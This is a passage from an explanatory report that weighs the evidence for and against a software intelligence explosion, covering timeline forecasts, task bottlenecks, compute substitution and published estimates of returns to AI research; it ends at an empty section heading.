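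In the median case of the December 2025 version, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than ten months at a ratio of 0.7 and about six and a half years at 1.2.

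Even in the median case, the wait for superintelligence need not be long, because in the full model compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. Those figures include adjustments for factors the model omits, such as AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo trusted the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of dates.

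The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The mid-year *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) shifted slightly earlier again and added a new way to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up at 2×, expected the excess over 1× to double every five months, and placed the Automated Coder at a speed-up of 20×. For the excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

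The starting figure is uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a rise in speed-up from 1.25× to 4× in seven months, but they probably overestimate, and Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present speed-up is 1.04×. Even from 1.04×, the rise would take less than four years if the five-month doubling held, so the result is more sensitive to the doubling time than to today's speed-up. Estimates based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. However, the agreement is weaker evidence because the same few people picked the numbers for all three estimates.

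The mid-2026 version of the model also includes the training run that a company needs before it can use a software improvement, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Early results from a test of AI's research taste led Lifland to assume that taste improves faster and matters more, which makes takeoff faster. The model still leaves out AI's effect on chip research, and one of the forecasters thinks that including it would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. All of the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can and that governments don't hold them back.

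The original version of this model has 33 parameters, and it is unclear how much its results depend on the details. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters. With compute and algorithms improving at the rates of early 2026, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most simulations, by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher and AI is a thousand to ten million times more efficient. The note concludes that existing trends would probably still lead to extremely powerful AI within about that time, even if neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste arrives early.

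## The view that bottlenecks prevent an explosion

People who doubt an explosion mostly accept that AI will speed up AI research. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. These skeptics question whether the speed-up can sustain itself when some tasks still need people, ideas keep getting harder to find, and experiments need computing power that AI workers can't supply by thinking harder.

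### The slowest task sets the pace

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant. The other 10 days remain, so the project goes 10 times faster. If AI makes 99 days' worth instant, the project goes 100 times faster. Going from 90% to 99% therefore speeds up the project tenfold, as much as going from 0% to 90%. Until AI can do the last day's work, getting better at the other 99 days' work won't make the project any faster.

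Even the tenfold gain assumes that people can move to the remaining work. If only specialists can do the last tenth, and they were already working at full capacity, making everything else instant doesn't increase output.

Charles Jones, whose 1995 equation underlies most takeoff models, is also among the economists who take bottlenecks most seriously. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat tasks as "weak links", meaning that every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output. To see how much this mattered in the past, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. They combined the answers with official statistics on output, wages and capital.

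In private business since 1950, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If machines had improved just as fast but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

That figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap is 0.1 points rather than 3.6. The result also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes tasks poor substitutes. With σ at 0.1, the lost growth is at least 57%.

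Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of the work people are now paid for, with infinite productivity. People earn about two thirds of national income, so this work is about a third of the economy. By their calculation, output rises by only 18%. The calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people and machines that AI replaces do nothing else. If they could all move to the remaining work, the same assumptions would give a gain of about 78%, which is much larger but still finite.

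Jones and Tonetti also simulate two scenarios for future growth. If machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

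So this model has a threshold too. In the slower simulation, the path where machines eventually do every task and the path where people keep 3% of tasks forever look the same for about 75 years. After that, the fully automated path explodes and the other slows down. Weak links can delay an explosion by decades, but they prevent it only if some of them are permanent.

### Whether AI research has the same weak links

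Forecasters who expect faster growth say that Jones and Tonetti underestimate how general AI will be. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that they assume a fixed set of tasks, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because automation will come earlier than they assume. Unlike a threshing machine, which removes one weak link, an AI that could learn any job a person can do would remove most of them at about the same time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to the weight economists give to weak links.

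The model is also hard to apply to a software intelligence explosion because Jones and Tonetti's simulated economy produces ideas with the same mix of tasks as everything else. Research therefore can't be automated before house wiring or kindergarten teaching, two of their examples of work that people may keep for decades. But AI research happens mostly on computers, and AI companies are trying to automate it first. The simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues automated software research well ahead of other work, and reached a singularity within six years. The two models give different results mostly because only the second automates software research before other work.

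Research also has weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that, by the same logic, the risks may come faster, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link.

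The share of AI research that needs close human involvement may be falling quickly. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Even if that 26% took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. This supports the sceptics' view that bottlenecks limit progress today, but the rapid rise in AI's share is evidence against those bottlenecks lasting, provided the remaining work isn't much harder to automate.

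*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this change. Tasks remain poor substitutes for one another, but each improvement in technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and shrinks the bottleneck, the share of tasks that only people can do. How fast that share has to shrink depends on the effect of partial automation, which is a separate question. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

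### Each improvement buys less

Naam thinks the feedback loop is too weak even if AI can do research without people. Drawing on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a current recursive reproduction number between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, all the feedback adds only a quarter to the original improvement, and at 0.1 it adds a ninth.

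The economics blogger Smith, who published Naam's essay, summarises its evidence in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). OpenAI's data indicate that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. Because returns diminish, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the one before. Keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more compute and money. When Naam wrote the essay in September 2026, there was no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

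Smith also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated, but research spending has grown so much that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

In the research equation, each doubling of software efficiency takes more research labour than the last whenever β is above zero, even in cases that end in an explosion. Progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much labour as the one before, and slows if it takes more than twice as much. The multiple is 1.78 when returns to research, r, are 1.2, and 2.38 when r is 0.8. A chart of the labour required would look much the same in both cases, so we can't count Garicano and Imas's finding for or against an explosion without an estimate of r.

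The other evidence is also open to dispute. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* This doesn't contradict Naam, because a task of several days is still a small part of a project that lasts months. But the tasks would only have to become some tens of times longer to cover the whole project.

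METR found in a November 2026 report that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The report is hard to check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned it shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. Even if AI did cause the speed-up, that doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

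Cunningham and colleagues are less pessimistic than Naam. They roughly estimate that the loop is at 0.6 of the threshold, so it would need to be only 1.7 times stronger. But their estimate relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high, so the real value could be closer to Naam's. Even a fivefold or tenfold shortfall might not last long if the loop is getting stronger. If its strength doubled every year, for example, it would reach the threshold in two to three and a half years. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he "could well be next".

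### Whether more researchers help

*Situational Awareness*, in the chapter "II. From AGI to Superintelligence", describes a scenario in which a laboratory has more than 100,000 AI workers for each of the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory. The AI workers would make at least five orders of magnitude of progress in a year, which would take about a decade at the usual rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

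In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that the more agents and compute a laboratory uses on a problem, the more loss and repetition it gets. It also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who expected progress in understanding intelligence to make further progress harder.

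In the research equation, λ accounts for duplicated work. A thousand times as many researchers speed up research 63-fold if λ is 0.6, but only 8-fold if λ is 0.3. A lower λ also makes an explosion less likely, because it lowers r. Estimates of λ are based on human researchers. Eth and Davidson expect AI workers to duplicate less work, but copies of one system might tend to have the same ideas.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics. He thinks AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times in both fields. He also thinks AI research contains many easy improvements for a worker who is very persistent and knows neighbouring fields.

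But checking a new training method takes far more computing power than checking a proof, because a laboratory usually has to train a model with it. Even then, a promising result on a small model may not hold for a large one. If many researchers have to wait for the same chips, adding more researchers may achieve little.

### How much compute each researcher needs

Final training runs use a small part of laboratories' research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's total in 2024, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Whether software alone could produce an explosion therefore depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

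Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. A delivery company needs one driver for each van. If the price of vans halves, the company won't buy two for each driver, because the second would stand idle, so σ for vans and drivers is near zero. A restaurant can wash its dishes by hand or by machine. If machines get cheaper, it buys more of them and employs fewer people, so σ is high. If the price of machines halves relative to wages, the number of machines per worker stays the same at σ = 0, doubles at σ = 1 and quadruples at σ = 2.

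The next table shows how much total research effort increases when a laboratory adds researchers but no compute. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and leaves out duplicated work.

| σ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times | 100,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | about 25,000 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 316 |
| ½ | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At σ = ½, the 100,000-fold increase in the workforce would only double the research effort, and a billion more AI workers would add almost nothing. Above σ = 1, the number of researchers matters far more than the shortage of chips.

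Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, the usual condition for an explosion applies: r must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of human researchers would produce an explosion. They consider that fairly implausible.

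### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what laboratories had bought. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. σ is high if a laboratory buys much more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

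Measuring compute directly gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes. A second version, which measured compute by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models, gave −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so laboratories would need researchers and large experiments in nearly fixed proportions.

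The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose, in a simplified example, that wages stay the same, compute becomes 10 times cheaper and the largest models need 100 times more of it, so a full-scale experiment costs 10 times as much. Over the same period, a laboratory goes from spending equal amounts on staff and compute to spending three times as much on compute as on staff.

If compute is measured in units of computing, it became much cheaper and the laboratory bought 30 times as much per researcher, which implies a σ of about 1.5. If it is measured in experiments, the price of each one rose tenfold, but the laboratory still increased the share of its budget that it spent on them. It now runs 30% as many per researcher, which implies a σ of about 0.5. The dispute is therefore about whether researchers need a certain amount of computing, in which case they can probably find ways around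 a shortage, or need to test ideas on the largest models, in which case they probably can't.

Neither estimate is solid, because nobody outside the laboratories knew how much compute had gone to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That ratio conflicts with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, although the two may use different definitions. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

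The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of one. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the difference between 0.89 and 2.58 is crucial to whether an explosion can happen. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

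### How far compute could cut the returns

In the middle case, σ = 1, extra researchers always help, but a shortage of compute reduces their effect. Whitfill and Wu's condition then becomes

r × (labour's share of research) > 1

If laboratories divide their budgets sensibly, labour's contribution to research output roughly matches its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With the other two thirds going to compute, the effective return is a third of r, so r has to exceed three for an explosion. The usual estimates of r are lower, though they vary widely. Calculating r from the history of AI research without accounting for compute could therefore overestimate the strength of the feedback loop threefold.

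The adjustment assumes that σ is exactly one, which is convenient but has little evidence behind it. If σ is below one, the shortage gets worse as AI workers multiply, and if σ is above one, the shortage matters less as they do. The spending shares are also uncertain, because laboratories publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets.

Progress could also be rapid under a compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments were the limiting factor, research effort could still grow about that fast. Progress would then depend on chip production and investment, and AI could not accelerate it much through software alone.

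### Whether experiments can become cheaper

The main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient on the same chips. A laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers, and if each experiment needs half as much computing, it can also run twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. This removes both the bottleneck and the threefold reduction in returns.

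Data support this reply. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction by a factor of 700, according to Cunningham and colleagues. AI has already contributed a little to such savings. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

But a laboratory that can train GPT-2 700 times more cheaply uses the savings to train a better model, and an experiment at the scale of that model still takes as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms therefore don't increase the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory can run. The reply works only if experiments can stay small while the best models grow.

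Researchers may be able to predict full-scale results from small experiments. If each test needs only a thousandth of the compute, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-scale test would use. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage like this speeds up research without changing whether it explodes. To remove the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that tests could keep shrinking relative to the largest models.

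The data on this point favour the sceptics. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. Over three years, the gains would be about 3.4-fold and 16-fold, so small tests would have missed most of the improvement. Researchers might still have used them to identify which ideas were worth trying, even if the tests understated how much each would help.

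AI researchers could also waste less compute by choosing better experiments. If a laboratory learns nothing from nine out of ten experiments, choosing perfectly would let it learn ten times as much from the same compute. This gain could happen only once, unless better judgement also led to more informative kinds of experiment. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, improving judgement was enough for self-sustaining acceleration in 38% of cases, but those simulations use assumed values for how quickly judgement improves.

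There is little direct evidence about AI's judgement. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues review, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's. Another found that AI had weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. A high rating for an idea doesn't show that testing it would be a good use of compute.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers can't easily estimate σ from purchasing records, because laboratories hired more people, bought more chips and trained larger models at the same time. A laboratory could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some teams more researchers and others more compute, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu planned trials of this kind in 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such an experiment as an option for laboratories and described it as expensive.

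They also suggest cheaper versions, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking a laboratory's managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Other experiments could test how often improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. It would also help to know how much of past software progress came from better training data, since a laboratory may not be able to get more good data by running more AI researchers.

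The table for σ suggests that an experiment to estimate σ needs a large increase in the number of researchers. With twice as many researchers, research effort rises by 33% if σ is ½ and by 46% if σ is 2, a difference that chance could easily hide. With a thousand times as many, it doubles if σ is ½ and rises 266-fold if σ is 2. No laboratory could hire enough people for that test, but a laboratory could give one team a thousand times as many AI workers and leave the team's budget for experiments unchanged.

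## Whether research returns are high enough while people still do part of the work

Once AI does all AI research, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if r, the returns to research, is above one. Published estimates of r for different kinds of software range from 0.8 to 3.5, and those for the software most like modern AI are mostly between 0.8 and 2. But it may take years before AI does all the research, and until then acceleration also depends on how quickly AI learns the tasks that still need people.

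### Growth divided by growth

When research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, software efficiency grows r times as fast, so the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. If the number of researchers doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2.

This shortcut can go badly wrong, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* when they studied the chess program Stockfish. Its developers keep unusually good records, including how many rating points each version gains. Doubling the computing time adds about 100 points, so a version that is 100 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing the two gives an r of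 2.4, whereas fitting the whole research equation to the daily records gives 0.83.

The shortcut assumes that the growth in research can sustain the current growth in efficiency. With r at 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. According to the fitted equation, Stockfish was improving faster than that because easy ideas remained, and its progress would have slowed as they ran out. Much of AI research is also young, so the same error could inflate other estimates. Researchers usually can't check for this error because they know only the average rate of progress over several years.

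The chess estimate is only a little more than one standard error (0.15) below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it more weight than the estimates for other fields because its data are the best, and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion.

A longer record doesn't always help. Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25 for the US economy from 1948 to 2014. But the number of researchers and productivity rose together so steadily that it is hard to separate the effect of duplicated work, λ, from that of ideas getting harder to find, β. For that purpose, the 67 yearly figures contain about as much information as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. This uncertainty matters for takeoff because λ affects how quickly the doublings get shorter.

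### What counts as research

Erdil and colleagues counted the people who published papers in computer vision, the field of teaching software to recognise images. Training efficiency in the field doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and they estimated r at 1.44. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted papers instead of people and estimated r at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

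Counting a field's own papers leaves out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by the staff and compute a leading laboratory uses. From late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. That is 1.2 doublings of staff, 1.9 of compute and 1.6 of efficiency a year. If compute makes up two thirds of research input and staff one third, the input doubles about 1.7 times a year, and r is 0.96. If only staff are counted, r is 1.3.

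The estimate of r for language models is 0.96, 1.3 or 1.89, depending on whether research input means a laboratory's staff and compute, its staff alone, or the field's papers. None of these measures is obviously wrong. OpenAI also learns from academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. Including it would make measured research input grow more slowly and so raise the estimate.

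All these estimates also rely on an equation that economists developed for whole economies, where research grows by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation may not hold when research effort grows a thousandfold in a few years, as it would in an explosion.

### What counts as efficiency

The feedback loop depends on reducing the compute needed to run AI, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the available chips. Most of the estimates measure something else. The computer vision estimates measure the compute needed to train a system, and an estimate for game-playing AI measures how much practice the system needs. Epoch AI cautions that neither exactly matches the efficiency in the model, so a result above one does not necessarily mean an explosion.

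Running costs are hard to measure too. Karthik Tadepalli of the AI policy organisation GovAI reviews the evidence in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. But part of the fall comes from better hardware, and part from companies using more compute in training so that the finished model is cheaper to run. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not keep gaining from either. An attempt to isolate the effect of better algorithms, based on openly available models and a graduate-level science test, gives an estimated price fall of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

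Efficiency gains can also depend on scale. One study that Tadepalli uses retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. The rest came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI researchers might find far fewer gains of this kind.

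### How the published estimates compare

Some estimates include a lot of judgement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from an r of 1.4 for computer vision and makes five adjustments:

- It doubles the estimate to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable.
- It raises it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
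- It lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- It lowers it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for ideas that work only on larger hardware.
- It lowers it to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI takes over.

Without the first adjustment, the estimate would already be about 0.85 before the last reduction. Forethought allows for any value from 0.4 to 3.6 and has little confidence in the exact numbers. In an earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware.

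The table compares the main estimates. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals, except for Forethought's, which is a judgement.

| Field | r | Range | What counts as research input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | tests run each day | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | people publishing papers | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | papers | Ho and Whitfill |
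| Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | number of researchers | Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | papers | Ho and Whitfill |
| Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | staff at leading laboratories | Tadepalli |

Five of the six ranges include 1. The exception is the estimate for language models based on papers, which falls to 0.96 when it is based on staff and compute instead. The estimates are also not independent. At least three use the same nine-month doubling time for computer vision, so their similarity is weaker evidence than it seems.

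### Why cheaper AI and more capable AI are both needed

In the usual research equation, a better researcher is equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for doing less of another. AI can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest.

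AI then improves in two ways. It becomes more efficient, meaning a chip does more work on the tasks AI can already do, and more capable, meaning AI can do a larger share of the tasks. Getting better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency. In the model, many mediocre attempts can therefore still replace one excellent attempt, but only within a single task.

The next table uses Tadepalli's formula to show how much research a laboratory can do compared with its human staff working alone. AI labour is given as a multiple of the staff's labour, so 100 means a hundred times as much. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the total, but an abundance of other kinds partly makes up for it.

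| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 210 | 960 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 350 | 39,000 |
| unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 130,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 100 to 100,000 raises research capacity by less than a tenth, because people still have to do the other half. When AI labour is only 10, raising the automated share from 90% to 99% does not increase research capacity. The laboratory still has 11 units of labour, 10 from AI and 1 from people, and an AI that can do more kinds of task only divides the same labour among more of them.

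The bottom row follows from a short formula:

highest research capacity = (human-only share)^(−1/(1−σ))

When 90% of research tasks are automated, people can put ten times as much effort into the remaining 10%. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, research capacity could be at most 10 times the human level. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. In both cases, only automating more of the tasks can raise the limit.

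For an explosion, both kinds of improvement have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that when the level of AI technology rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the human-only share shrinks by μ%. Tadepalli shows that progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios are above one:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

If the level of technology is measured by efficiency, η is 1 and the first ratio is r, so only the second condition is new. In earlier examples, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 gave an r of 1.2. With those values and σ at 0.61, the human-only share of tasks has to shrink by at least 20% each time efficiency doubles, for example from 50% to 40% and then to 32%. If it shrinks by only 10% each time, the human tasks eventually become the bottleneck and progress slows, even though r is 1.2 and AI labour keeps getting cheaper. If tasks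 could not substitute for one another at all, the share would have to shrink by 44% each time.

### From time horizons to a share of research

There is no public list of all the tasks in AI research that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

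The method assumes that AI can do every task that takes people less time than its time horizon, and none that take longer. The automated share is the fraction of all working hours that people would spend on the shorter tasks. To estimate how working hours divide between short and long tasks, Tadepalli took 96 METR tasks that people had completed and fitted a curve to those longer than four hours. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people do half the work, one doubling reduces their share to 20% and the next to 8%.

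Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, but part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, or about 1.3 doublings a year. Over the same period, the staff of leading laboratories doubled about 1.2 times a year, so each doubling of research effort came with roughly one doubling of the time horizon from software alone. That doubling divides the human-only share by about 2.5. With σ at 0.61, this raises the limit on research capacity 11-fold, or about 3.45 doublings, so the capability returns are 3.45. A twofold rise would be enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

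This looks comfortably above one, but the curve is based on few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. Fitting the curve only to tasks longer than one hour lowers the capability returns to about 1.4, as does keeping the original curve but setting σ to zero. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5, so the condition holds under either pessimistic assumption alone but not under both. Nobody has measured σ between research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an economic model of automation, and the closest direct evidence is a pair of conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu for researchers and compute.

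METR's tasks may also be too short to represent research. For a time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest that METR considered reliable in May 2026, the curve implies that AI can do 88% of the work. Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision. These figures are not directly comparable, because being able to do a task half the time is a much lower bar than doing it with little supervision. Tadepalli's calculation also needs only the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, not its size. But if real research contains many more long projects than METR's tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon would automate less of it, and the rate would be wrong too.

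### Why efficiency is the closer call

Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency, giving half the weight to the cost of running AI and a sixth to each of the others. The last column shows what the efficiency returns would be using each measure alone.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
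| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image recognition to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

With returns of 1.07, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would slow if that figure were below 2. The estimate could easily be wrong by more than that margin. It compares growth over different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022, the running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025, and the other measures cover about a decade. It also counts only the staff of leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by about 23% a year, which would raise the efficiency returns above 4. That is probably too high, because much of the sector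 doesn't work on the most advanced models, but leading laboratories do use ideas from outside.

The measures may also miss some of what counts as efficiency in the model. A new AI that writes better code for the same price is an efficiency gain in the model, but the cost of reaching a fixed score doesn't fully capture it. Forethought doubled its estimate to allow for more capable AI. Tadepalli doesn't adjust the efficiency returns in this way, although some of the same progress appears in the capability returns.

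Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times to see how these uncertainties combine. In 95% of draws, the efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52 and the capability returns between 0.60 and 8.22. The median capability return was 2.01, well below the main estimate of 3.45, because the ranges for σ and the task-length curve extend further down than up.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
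|---|---|
| Both conditions met | 49% |
| Only the capability condition met | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition met | 7% |
| Neither condition met | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, not a forecast of the chance of an explosion. When the central estimate for one condition is almost exactly at the threshold and the uncertainty is large, about half the draws will fall on each side. Other reasonable choices would change the 49%. For example, if the efficiency estimate came only from the cost of running AI, the efficiency condition would hold in about three quarters of draws instead of 56%.

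The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. If scarce compute cut returns to a third, as in a simple case that Ho and Whitfill work out, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.36. However, AI could make an explosion more likely by developing better research judgement than any person, which the model treats only as doing an existing task more efficiently.

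The simulation is more useful for showing which measurement matters most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion happened in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing exactly how fast the time horizon was growing would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because the capability condition usually holds anyway. METR's charts get far more attention than running costs do, but in this model they are of little use for judging whether software progress can sustain itself.

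### No fixed share that starts an explosion

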